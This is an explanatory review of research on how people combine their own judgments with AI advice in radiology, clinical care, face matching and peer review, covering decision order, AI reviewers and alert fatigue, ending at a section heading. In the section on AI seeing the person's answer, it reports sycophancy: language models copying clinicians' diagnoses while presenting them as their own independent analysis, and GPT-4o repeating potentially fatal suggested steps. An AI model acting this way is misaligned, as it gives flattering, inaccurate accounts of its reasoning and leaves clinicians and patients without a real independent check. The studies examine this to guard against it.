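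Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They were more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. The drop in accuracy shows that they did not weigh the predictions correctly. Someone who knows how informative a prediction is can ignore an uninformative one, so seeing it should not make their judgments worse on average.

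Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologists' readings of the same films with and without AI to estimate how much weight they gave their own reading and the AI's evidence. Correct updating would give each a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. These weights are hard to reconcile with strong anchoring on the AI, which would have kept the radiologists too close to its answer.

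The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and judged it harmless. If the AI estimates a 30% chance of disease based on that same shadow, the estimate may look like new evidence. When the AI's estimates fell between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. Collins is right that experts can give AI too little weight, but telling them to give it more would not correct this double counting.

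When an AI sees only the image, a radiologist should be able to add most by using the patient's clinical history. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, had radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history, and compared their assessments with a fully informed reference. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had most to offer. When radiologists also saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed, and their assessments in those cases moved farther from the reference.

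A patient's history should lose some of its value when an AI makes the evidence from the image more precise, because less uncertainty is left for the history to remove. The study's Bayesian benchmark is an estimate of how large this justified loss would be for a radiologist who weighted each source by its precision. In an invented example, history improves a radiologist's assessments by 10 points without AI, and would improve them by 7 points with AI if the radiologist weighted the sources this way. The justified loss is then 3 points. The observed loss was about 2.6 times the benchmark, which in this example would be 7.8 points and would leave the history worth only 2.2 points.

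The exact ratio depends on how precise the researchers assume the AI is in their model. If radiologists had good reason to think it was more precise than that, more of the loss would be justified. The reversal is harder to justify, because someone who updates correctly might gain little from the history but should not do worse with it.

The radiologists appear to have changed how they searched. They remained active but engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction, and the researchers conclude that AI changed their attention more than their effort. A hospital that checked only reading times could miss this, since AI slowed radiologists by about 4% in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Logs of whether radiologists open the notes, and for how long, would be more informative. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and among all but the most skilled groups.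 It would therefore be hard to avoid by withholding the AI from a few weak readers or difficult films.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that history improved accuracy, by 4%, but they found no significant evidence that the benefit depended on whether the AI was present. Both findings could be true, because an average over all cases can hide a large loss in the minority where history matters most. Until someone reproduces the 2.6 figure, it is better evidence that crowding out can happen than of how much a particular hospital should expect.

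### Early advice to teams

A team can also cut short its search for evidence by discussing the problem less. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, another INSEAD working paper, reports two laboratory experiments in which researchers varied whether and when teams received an algorithm's advice on a prediction task. In the first, teams made better decisions when the advice came earlier, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into what the researchers call joint sense-making, or working out together what the problem involved and how the available predictors related to the outcome.

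The second experiment reproduced these results and varied the algorithm's quality. When quality was low, early advice made the teams perform worse because they relied on it more and had done less of their own thinking.

For teams with a good algorithm, following early advice was reasonable and improved their performance on the immediate task. But the researchers argue that later advice does more to build a team's shared understanding and long-term expertise. A hospital that measured only current accuracy would not detect weaker expertise among its radiologists as long as its program worked well. The problem could appear after a change of scanner or patient population made the program less accurate, because the radiologists would need their own understanding of the cases to notice the decline.

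## Asking the person to decide first

A hospital that wants its radiologists to keep forming their own opinions can have them record a conclusion before they see the program's answer, then let them keep or change their conclusion. A radiologist who has already studied the film should be better able to notice when the program is wrong, but may also be less willing to accept that it is right.

### The procedure and its weak points

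Most experiments on this order use the judge-advisor procedure, often with additions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice, and had to select the features highlighted in the AI's explanation as a check that they had read it. The last step also varies. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the final screen already showed the participant's first choice, so anyone who wanted to keep it only had to confirm it.

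People may put little effort into the first answer. A radiologist who knows that the program's answer is one click away can enter "normal" after a glance, which makes the process effectively AI-first. A radiologist who took the first answer seriously may instead defend it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research in which people found it hard to reverse decisions they had put effort into, and felt more regret after a reversal even when it had improved the result. Reopening a finished case also takes time that a busy department may not have.

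Asking for a first answer is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick, intuitive judgment so that people think more analytically. Medical researchers had already tried such techniques to improve diagnosis when Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied them to AI advice in 2021. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that their participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less often than people who saw its answer first, though it still influenced both groups. Buçinca and colleagues also tried delaying the advice and giving it only on request. Fogliato and colleagues report that cognitive forcing took extra time and made people trust the AI less.

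### Specialists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of deciding first on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI, which combined eight image classifiers, gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after they had given their own answers on all 33 findings. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had seen it.

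The final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. These figures are not very informative by themselves, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings and a radiologist who answered "no" to everything would also have matched it 89% of the time. The groups differed more clearly on the flagged findings. The AI-first group marked 71% of them as present, and the human-first group marked 65%. Most of this difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%.

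The human-first group agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the subset of findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, the human-first group was 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the AI-first group. When the AI was wrong, the human-first group was 66% accurate and the AI-first group 62%. The AI was right on 94% of all findings. If it was right about as often on this subset, seeing its answers first would raise accuracy across the subset by nearly 2 points through the cases where the AI was right, and lower it by about a quarter of a point through the cases where it was wrong. With so few radiologists, none of these differences is precise, and overall accuracy was almost the same (91% AI-first and 90% human-first).

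The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The average acceptance rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets were at least four times as high. The radiologists nearly ignored the AI, although it was more accurate than they were.

They also spent no more time per image than the AI-first group (about 190 seconds on average in both). This is not clearly good news, because they often spent very little time on the AI's results. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and gave it a much lower rating for speeding up their work. The AI-first group was also more likely to want a colleague's opinion after marking a finding that the AI had not flagged (11% of such findings, compared with 6%), which suggests that disagreeing with the AI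 made them more hesitant.

### First answers that did not last

Agudo and colleagues found the opposite problem in two experiments on criminal cases. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The officials see the system's estimate first and then confirm or modify it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

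In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants from witness statements. The researchers scripted the "AI", which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Every participant gave their own judgment and, in a separate step, confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The two groups differed only in which step came first. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the verdict that the witnesses supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment.

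This advantage largely disappeared when the human-first group saw the AI's assessment. When they confirmed or modified it, only 43% gave the right verdict, not significantly more than the 34% in the AI-first group at the same step. The number of right verdicts in the human-first group fell from 49 to 32, although only 10 of its 74 members adopted the AI's answer. They could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, so at least seven people who had been right must have switched to "medium". Wrong advice can therefore make a decision worse even when the person doesn't adopt it, and a hospital that counted only accepted advice would miss this.

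The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. People now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI to guilt, those who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had seen the AI's assessment put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. But the decisions made with the AI's help were again about equally poor, with 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group getting all three cases right.

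These experiments are good evidence that people make better judgments before seeing wrong advice than after. They are much weaker evidence that asking the person first improves the final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third party resolve disagreements between the person and the AI, which would preserve the person's first judgment.

### Conflicting results from physicians

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favour of having the person decide first. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received AI advice along with the clinical information, some after making an initial diagnosis, and some not at all. Those without AI were the least accurate, and those who diagnosed first were the most accurate. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice from the start,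 and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

This gain in discrimination is more valuable than a fall in agreement alone. In the recordings, the human-first physicians processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning, which may explain the gain. However, thinking aloud may itself discourage token first answers, so physicians who work in silence might benefit less.

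Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no such advantage. They assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to one of the two orders and gave them up to six written cases in an hour. The AI, a customised version of the language model GPT-4, offered diagnoses and next steps, compared them with the physician's, commented on each diagnosis and then answered questions. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

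The human-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's output and averaged 82% after. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The 3-point difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so this result does not show that the two orders are equally good.

The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). This was a secondary outcome, and the researchers used a t-test on individual cases, which treats several cases from one physician as if they came from different people and so may overstate the certainty of the result. The result is a reason to test the question again before preferring AI-first order.

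Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the human-first physicians were willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's output, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Six of the 43 departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Among those who followed it, the human-first order took about 92 seconds (15%) longer per case.

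In Introzzi's doctoral thesis at Milan-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, people estimated the asking prices of London homes from photographs and descriptions. Each participant priced 20 homes alone, 20 with advice from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash visible from the start and 20 with its advice shown after a first estimate. People relied on the advice to a similar degree in both advice conditions, and their estimates improved by similar amounts. Introzzi had expected more reliance and better estimates when the advice was visible from the start.

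*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI assistance for people scoring brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On measures based on the number of awakenings, scorers improved about four times as much when they used the AI as a final check as when they had it from the start. Timing did not significantly affect how well they identified individual awakenings overall. Many scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start because they thought it made them faster and more confident.

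### When the AI sees the person's answer

Another problem with asking the person to decide first is that a language model's advice may not be independent if it sees the person's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who decided first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not.

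To check whether the physician's answer had influenced the model's supposedly independent list, Everett and colleagues drew a random sample of 29 cases from each group. In the human-first sample, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the AI-first sample, the model had no physician's answer to copy, so the researchers compared its list with the diagnoses that human-first physicians had given for the same case. All three appeared in 3% of cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covered only two of the six written cases. Still, the gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance.

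One likely cause is that models are trained to give answers people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The resulting tendency to agree with users is called *sycophancy*. A physician may not notice it here, because the model presents the physician's diagnoses as its own.

An AI that sometimes copies the person's answer can lose much of its value as a check while losing little accuracy. In the earlier example, the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the AI copies the person's answer in half of all cases, its accuracy falls only to 80%, which might look tolerable in a test. But when the two agree, they are now right only 83% of the time, and the AI contradicts half as many of the person's errors, 42.5% instead of 85%.

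*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test how a clinician's input changes a model's diagnoses. The study used 61 published hospital cases and eight language models, or 21 versions counting different reasoning settings. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The models' lists had at least three diagnoses in common with an expert's list in 66% of runs before they received the expert's answers and in 94% afterward.

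After expert input, the models' lists included the right diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Part of this gain came from copying the expert's list, which always contained the right diagnosis. When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no meaningful change. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for that version of Gemini.

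Choosing a model that resists bad input does not fully solve the problem, because such a model may also resist correction. In the study, a simulated clinician disputed each model's diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and it always accepted the right diagnosis when its own was wrong. The versions of GPT-5 that used reasoning gave up a right diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but they corrected a wrong one only about 27% of the time.

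Wording can reduce the drift. Misleading input lowered the rate at which GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. A preface saying that the clinician was not confident closed this gap while preserving the benefit of expert input. Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across models, this reduced repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but it also discarded some helpful steps.

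For models that conform strongly, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" procedure, in which the model analyses the case before the clinician enters any reasoning. A hospital can do this and still have the clinician decide first, by running the model on the case alone, storing its answer, and revealing it only after the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. This keeps the two judgments independent, and it is more reliable than telling a model to ignore something it has already received.

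### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in much more than the order of the two judgments. The table also shows what happened to the person's first answer after they saw the advice, because this may matter as much as the order.

| Experiment | People | AI advice | What happened to the first answer | Human-first compared with AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Flags and confidence scores | It stood unless the person changed it | Less agreement with the AI; accuracy 90% and 91% |
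| Agudo and colleagues | 410 laypeople in two experiments | Scripted assessments without reasons | The person confirmed or modified the AI's assessment instead | No significant difference in assisted decisions when the AI was wrong |
| Yin and colleagues | Physicians | Advice with reasoning | The person could improve on it after advice | More accurate, and better at telling right advice from wrong |
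| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | GPT-4's diagnoses with comments and discussion | The person had to keep or revise it | 82% and 85%, not significantly different |
| Introzzi | People pricing London homes | Gemini's estimate with reasons | The person gave a second estimate | Similar accuracy and reliance |

The AI's accuracy explains some of the pattern, since accepting less advice usually lowers accuracy when the AI is much better than the person. This fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone averaged 87% and unaided physicians 75%, and the small advantage of the AI-first order among the veterinary radiologists. It does not explain Introzzi's result, because Gemini was also better than the participants and the two orders still gave similar results. It also does not explain why Yin and colleagues' physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong.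 *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that will vary both the order and warnings about the AI's accuracy, but it has no results yet.

Expertise explains less of the variation in results. Physicians took part in both medical trials, but only one trial found an advantage in having the person decide first. Among specialists who received the advice second, the veterinary radiologists almost never revised their answers, while the physicians often did.

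Explanations are a more promising candidate. The veterinary radiologists saw only a score and a triangle, so they had no argument to weigh against their own reading. Yin and colleagues attribute the benefit of deciding first partly to people engaging with the AI's reasoning, and in the sleep study the AI's transparency mattered most when scorers used it as a final check. Reasons may therefore be more useful to someone who already has an answer to compare them with. They do not guarantee an advantage, however, because GPT-4 and Gemini also gave reasons.

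None of the five experiments made the first answer binding, but they differed in how easily people could keep it. The veterinary radiologists kept theirs by doing nothing, and they changed about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, so their own earlier judgment counted only if they entered it again. This difference could explain why some specialists ignored a good AI while laypeople lost the benefit of having judged first. That is still a guess, because the two groups also differed in training, task and the quality of the AI. An experiment could test it by varying only which answer stands by default after the advice appears.

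A hospital that already has radiologists answer before they see the program's reading can compare their first and final answers to see how often they wrongly keep or change the first. If they often keep wrong answers on films that the program read correctly, the final screen should make them reconsider disagreements, and preferably show the program's reasons. If they often abandon right answers on films that the program misread, the final screen should keep their first answer as the default.

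## AI as reviewer of a decision already made

In most experiments where people decided first, they then saw the AI's answer on every case, even when it matched their own. An AI reviewer shows a message only when its answer differs from the person's. If a program and a radiologist agree on nine films in ten, the radiologist has to reopen only one, which suits a busy department. But the radiologist then has to judge what it means when no message appears on the other nine.

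Engineers call programs of this kind *critiquing systems*. Irandoust (2006), in an introduction written for Canada's defence research agency, defines them as programs that take a description of a problem and the user's partial or final solution, and critique that solution. These programs don't need to solve the whole problem themselves. For example, a program with data only on drug interactions can flag a prescription without being able to diagnose the patient.

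### What the designer has to settle

The designer first has to choose when the AI comments. It could comment whenever it disagrees with the person's decision, only when the disagreement might harm someone, or when the person asks.

An AI reviewing a person's decision can flag a problem or name an alternative. On a yes/no question these are the same, because an objection to "cancer" implies "no cancer". In an open-ended diagnosis, a flag such as "the fever is unexplained" prompts the doctor to recheck the evidence, while "consider pneumonia" gives the doctor an answer to copy without much thought.

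The designer also decides how hard the AI's comment is to ignore. It can sit behind an icon or block the screen until the person acknowledges it. Most AI reviewers leave the person's decision in place, but some can overrule it.

An early experiment suggests that critiques can help a great deal. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) studied medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood. Those who used a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly less often across four cases than those who had no decision support (p < 0.000005). However, no group received the same knowledge as advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a reviewer is better than an advisor. A rate pooled over four cases also can't show whether the technologists would have noticed a mistaken critique.

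### Advice on request and advice on disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer that was sometimes wrong. People recruited online in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was FaceNet, an openly available neural network, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often.

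In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. On half of the pairs they saw the AI's answer immediately, and on the other half they could press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. When people had to ask for the AI's answer, they were slightly less accurate on pairs it got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs it got wrong, though the second difference was not significant. They followed the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. An AI reviewer that answers only on request therefore doesn't help people who are wrong but too confident to ask.

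In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but sometimes saw its similarity rating only if they requested it. The rating was a percentage, and anything above 60% counted as a match. People requested it on 20% of the pairs that the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so their doubts had some basis. After requesting the rating, they agreed with the AI less often than when the rating appeared automatically. This made them less accurate when the AI was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was again about the same. Kokje and colleagues infer that people request an answer when they are undecided and a rating when they already doubt the answer. The rating came without reasons and did little to resolve that doubt.

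The third experiment tested the AI as a true reviewer. Eighty-six people judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with its answer visible from the start. For another 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. Both forms of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them.

| Outcome, as a share of all pairs | AI's answer visible from the start | AI's answer shown only on disagreement |
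|---|---|---|
| The final answer was right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| The person rejected a right AI answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| The person accepted a wrong AI answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| The person had already made the AI's error, so no message appeared | – | 1.9% |

Compared with giving advice from the start, using the AI as a reviewer seems to have more than halved over-reliance, from 2.1% to 0.9% of pairs. But on another 1.9% of pairs, the person made the same mistake as the AI, and no message appeared. If these pairs are included, the AI's errors became final answers more often with the reviewer (2.8%) than with advice from the start (2.1%).

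Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This describes how people responded to the reviewer's messages. They accepted 59% of its right objections and 16% of its wrong ones, whereas with advice visible from the start, their answers matched 94% of the AI's right answers and 28% of its wrong ones. But the two sets of figures cover different cases, because the reviewer's messages appeared only where people had already disagreed with the AI. Across all pairs, people rejected fewer of the AI's right answers with the reviewer than with advice visible from the start, as the table shows.

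The hit rate of 59% and false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.43 for the average rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets, so these participants were fairly good at telling right objections from wrong ones. However, there is little evidence on wrong objections, because the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs and each participant saw three of those with the AI as reviewer.

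### A reviewer in Kenyan clinics

A clinician's plan can go wrong in more ways than a face-matching decision, which has only two possible answers. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh that could indicate a heart defect while examining an infant with her stethoscope. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited AI Consult, a program that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect. One success is little evidence of how often such a program helps, but Penda Health, which runs the clinics, has taken part in two large studies of AI Consult.

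*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a program that sends a clinician's notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis. The clinician then sees a green tick if there are no concerns, a yellow bell with a comment they can open or ignore, or a red pop-up if there is a possible danger. They must acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing but may leave the decision unchanged.

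Penda arrived at these triggers by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to change it. A reviewer has to comment after the person has made a decision but before they have acted on it.

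The first study ran from January to April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study compared 39,849 patient visits with and without it. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

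In the first month, the reductions had been 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved nearly as often as the control group, for whom the program recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then made the program faster and more reliable, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. The benefit therefore came from the program combined with Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it, and another clinic that only installed the program might not get the same benefit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

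Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a later trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, without incentives to follow the program. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

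Experts also examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice unjustified in 72% of cases. If the experts were right, the clinicians' main problem was under-reliance, and a warning to be more sceptical of the alerts would have made under-reliance worse.

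### When people cannot sort the suggestions

The Kenyan experts judged alerts and decisions from written records, which leave out much of what happened during the visit. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined the patients in person. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers drafted plans for 660 patients, received comments from a large language model, and revised their plans. An on-site physician then saw each patient independently, treated them, and later rated both versions of the plan. For 491 patients, the two versions were unlabeled and in random order.

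Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But physicians found an error in 64% of the first drafts, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that was not significant.

Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, but the on-site physicians saw no significant improvement for the same patients. The disagreement seems to have come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have been right to value treating it more highly. But an AI reviewer that improves documentation can also appear to improve care more than it does, which is a reason for caution about the gains that Korom and colleagues found in written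 notes.

The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones (a d′ of about 0.1), so they were almost as likely to accept a bad suggestion as a good one. These figures are approximate, because another language model classified the suggestions and the physician's plan was not always the best one. The result still differs greatly from face matching, where a person can check an objection by looking at the two faces again. Rereading the notes would not help a health worker who has never learned when to order a urine test.

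The reviewer also depends on what the person writes down. If a health worker does not ask about a symptom, the model cannot take it into account. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms instead, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's.

People can respond to a good comment by making the wrong change. In one case, the model advised confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, but the example shows why a hospital should check what people change after a comment as well as whether they change anything.

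### Optional feedback and binding review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, where the decisions the AI reviewed were referees' assessments of submitted papers. A language model gave feedback on more than 20,000 of these reviews to reduce the number that were uninformative. The feedback arrived about an hour after a referee had submitted a review. Only the referee and the programme chairs could see it, and the referee was free to ignore it.

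*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of referees updated their reviews after receiving AI feedback. The updated reviews were about 80 words longer, and judges found them more informative. Referees also engaged more with the authors' replies. Some people will therefore revise finished work without any pressure to do so, though most of the referees did not. These outcomes measure how informative the reviews were, so they don't show whether referees distinguished correct feedback from incorrect feedback or judged the papers more accurately.

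In professional tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system tracks the ball, and when a call is reviewed, its ruling replaces the umpire's. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall after Hawk-Eye review was introduced. They also called more balls in, so wrong "in" calls made up a larger share of their mistakes. The researchers estimate that umpires cared more about avoiding wrong "out" calls once review was in place. One likely reason is that a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, which makes the correction more embarrassing.

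Radiologists under binding review might shift in a similar way. If the hospital treats an overruled "normal" as a serious failure and an overruled "suspicious" as a minor one, they have a reason to call more films suspicious. The shift would appear in their initial readings, before the program had commented.

### Signs that a reviewer is failing

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop attending to alerts after seeing too many that were not worth the interruption. Penda encountered it while testing AI Consult, which raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common to fix in every visit. Penda therefore made the threshold more lenient. A fault also made acknowledging one alert trigger another check, sometimes before the clinician had finished typing, which could cause a chain of pop-ups.

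Ignoring alerts can be reasonable when most of them are wrong, and how often they are wrong depends on the person's accuracy as well as the program's. In the earlier example, the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, so the AI is right in 65% of their disagreements. If a radiologist who is right 95% of the time uses the same program, and their errors are still unrelated, the program is right in only 23% of disagreements. A program that helps a trainee could therefore be a nuisance to a specialist.

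People with alert fatigue accept fewer of the AI's objections as the weeks pass, whether the objections are right or wrong. If they reject more of the wrong objections but still accept the right ones as often, they are learning. A hospital can also compare people who see the alerts with a group whose alerts stay hidden, as Penda did. If both groups leave the same share of problems unresolved, the alerts are having no effect.

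Asking people to report bad alerts is less reliable. In Kano, 56% of the health workers said at the end that the model's feedback had contained errors, but they had reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, possibly because each report required an explanation. Requiring a written reason for every refusal may likewise lead people to accept more alerts without agreeing with more of them.

Raising the threshold for a comment reduces alert fatigue but leaves more errors without a comment, and people may read silence as approval. How reliable that reading is varies widely. In the face-matching experiment, only 2.3% of the answers that drew no message were wrong, compared with about 12% of all first answers, so silence was good evidence that an answer was right. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the program's last treatment check was green. That was half the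 rate for red, but a clinician who took green to mean the treatment was correct would often have been mistaken. For diagnostic tests, physicians found errors in about 30% of visits whichever colour appeared, so the colour was of no use to clinicians.

Penda added the green tick to show that the check had run and found nothing, because clinicians would otherwise wait in case an alert was still coming. But the tick also looks like an endorsement. To find out whether staff read it that way, a hospital can have experts count the errors in a random sample of cases the program did not flag, then ask staff how many errors they think such cases contain. It is a warning sign if staff guess far too low, or if they stop asking colleagues for a second look when the program flags nothing.

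People may also make *less careful first decisions* when they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. If so, the share of first decisions that draw an objection would rise compared with a group whose objections stay hidden. At Penda, this share fell in the AI group. The program's first check of at least one part of the record was red in 45% of that group's visits initially and 35% later, while the control group's figure stayed between 45% and 50%.

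Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Some clinicians may also have learned what triggers the program's alerts. Missing vital signs were enough to set off a red alert, and recording them is good practice but does not by itself make the diagnosis right. A hospital should therefore have experts check a sample of first decisions directly. They should count missed cancers and false alarms separately, because an overall error rate would have hidden the change in the umpires' mistakes.

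## AI as devil's advocate or analyst

Unlike an AI reviewer, a devil's advocate raises an objection in every case, and an analyst gives no verdict. Designers propose both roles because people who receive only a counter-argument or a list of evidence have no answer to copy, so they may think harder about the case.

### Four targets of objection

An AI devil's advocate can argue against a person's answer, the majority view in a group, an AI's recommendation, or the person's reasoning. For each, the table gives an invented exchange about the shadow in the left lung.

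| Target | Position | Objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's view | A radiologist reports a harmless scar | "The edge is irregular, which is unusual for a scar." | "It has looked the same since 2019." |
| A group majority | Two of three doctors want to wait three months | "What would the patient lose by having a scan this week?" | "Nothing much. Let's book it." |
| The AI's recommendation | A program puts the chance of cancer at 80% | "The program had no access to the notes, which mention recent pneumonia." | "Then I'll repeat the film in six weeks." |
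| The person's reasoning | The radiologist calls the shadow harmless because it is small and the patient is young | "How sure would you be if you also considered that the patient smokes?" | "Less sure, but I'd still call it harmless." |

What a devil's advocate objects to affects which errors it can prevent. Objecting to the AI's recommendation gives people a reason to reject it, which helps if the recommendation is wrong and harms if it is right. Objecting to a person's answer pushes them towards the AI's answer if the two differ, and away from it if they agree. Questioning a person's reasoning need not favour any answer, since they can improve their reasons and keep their conclusion.

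### Objecting to the person's answer

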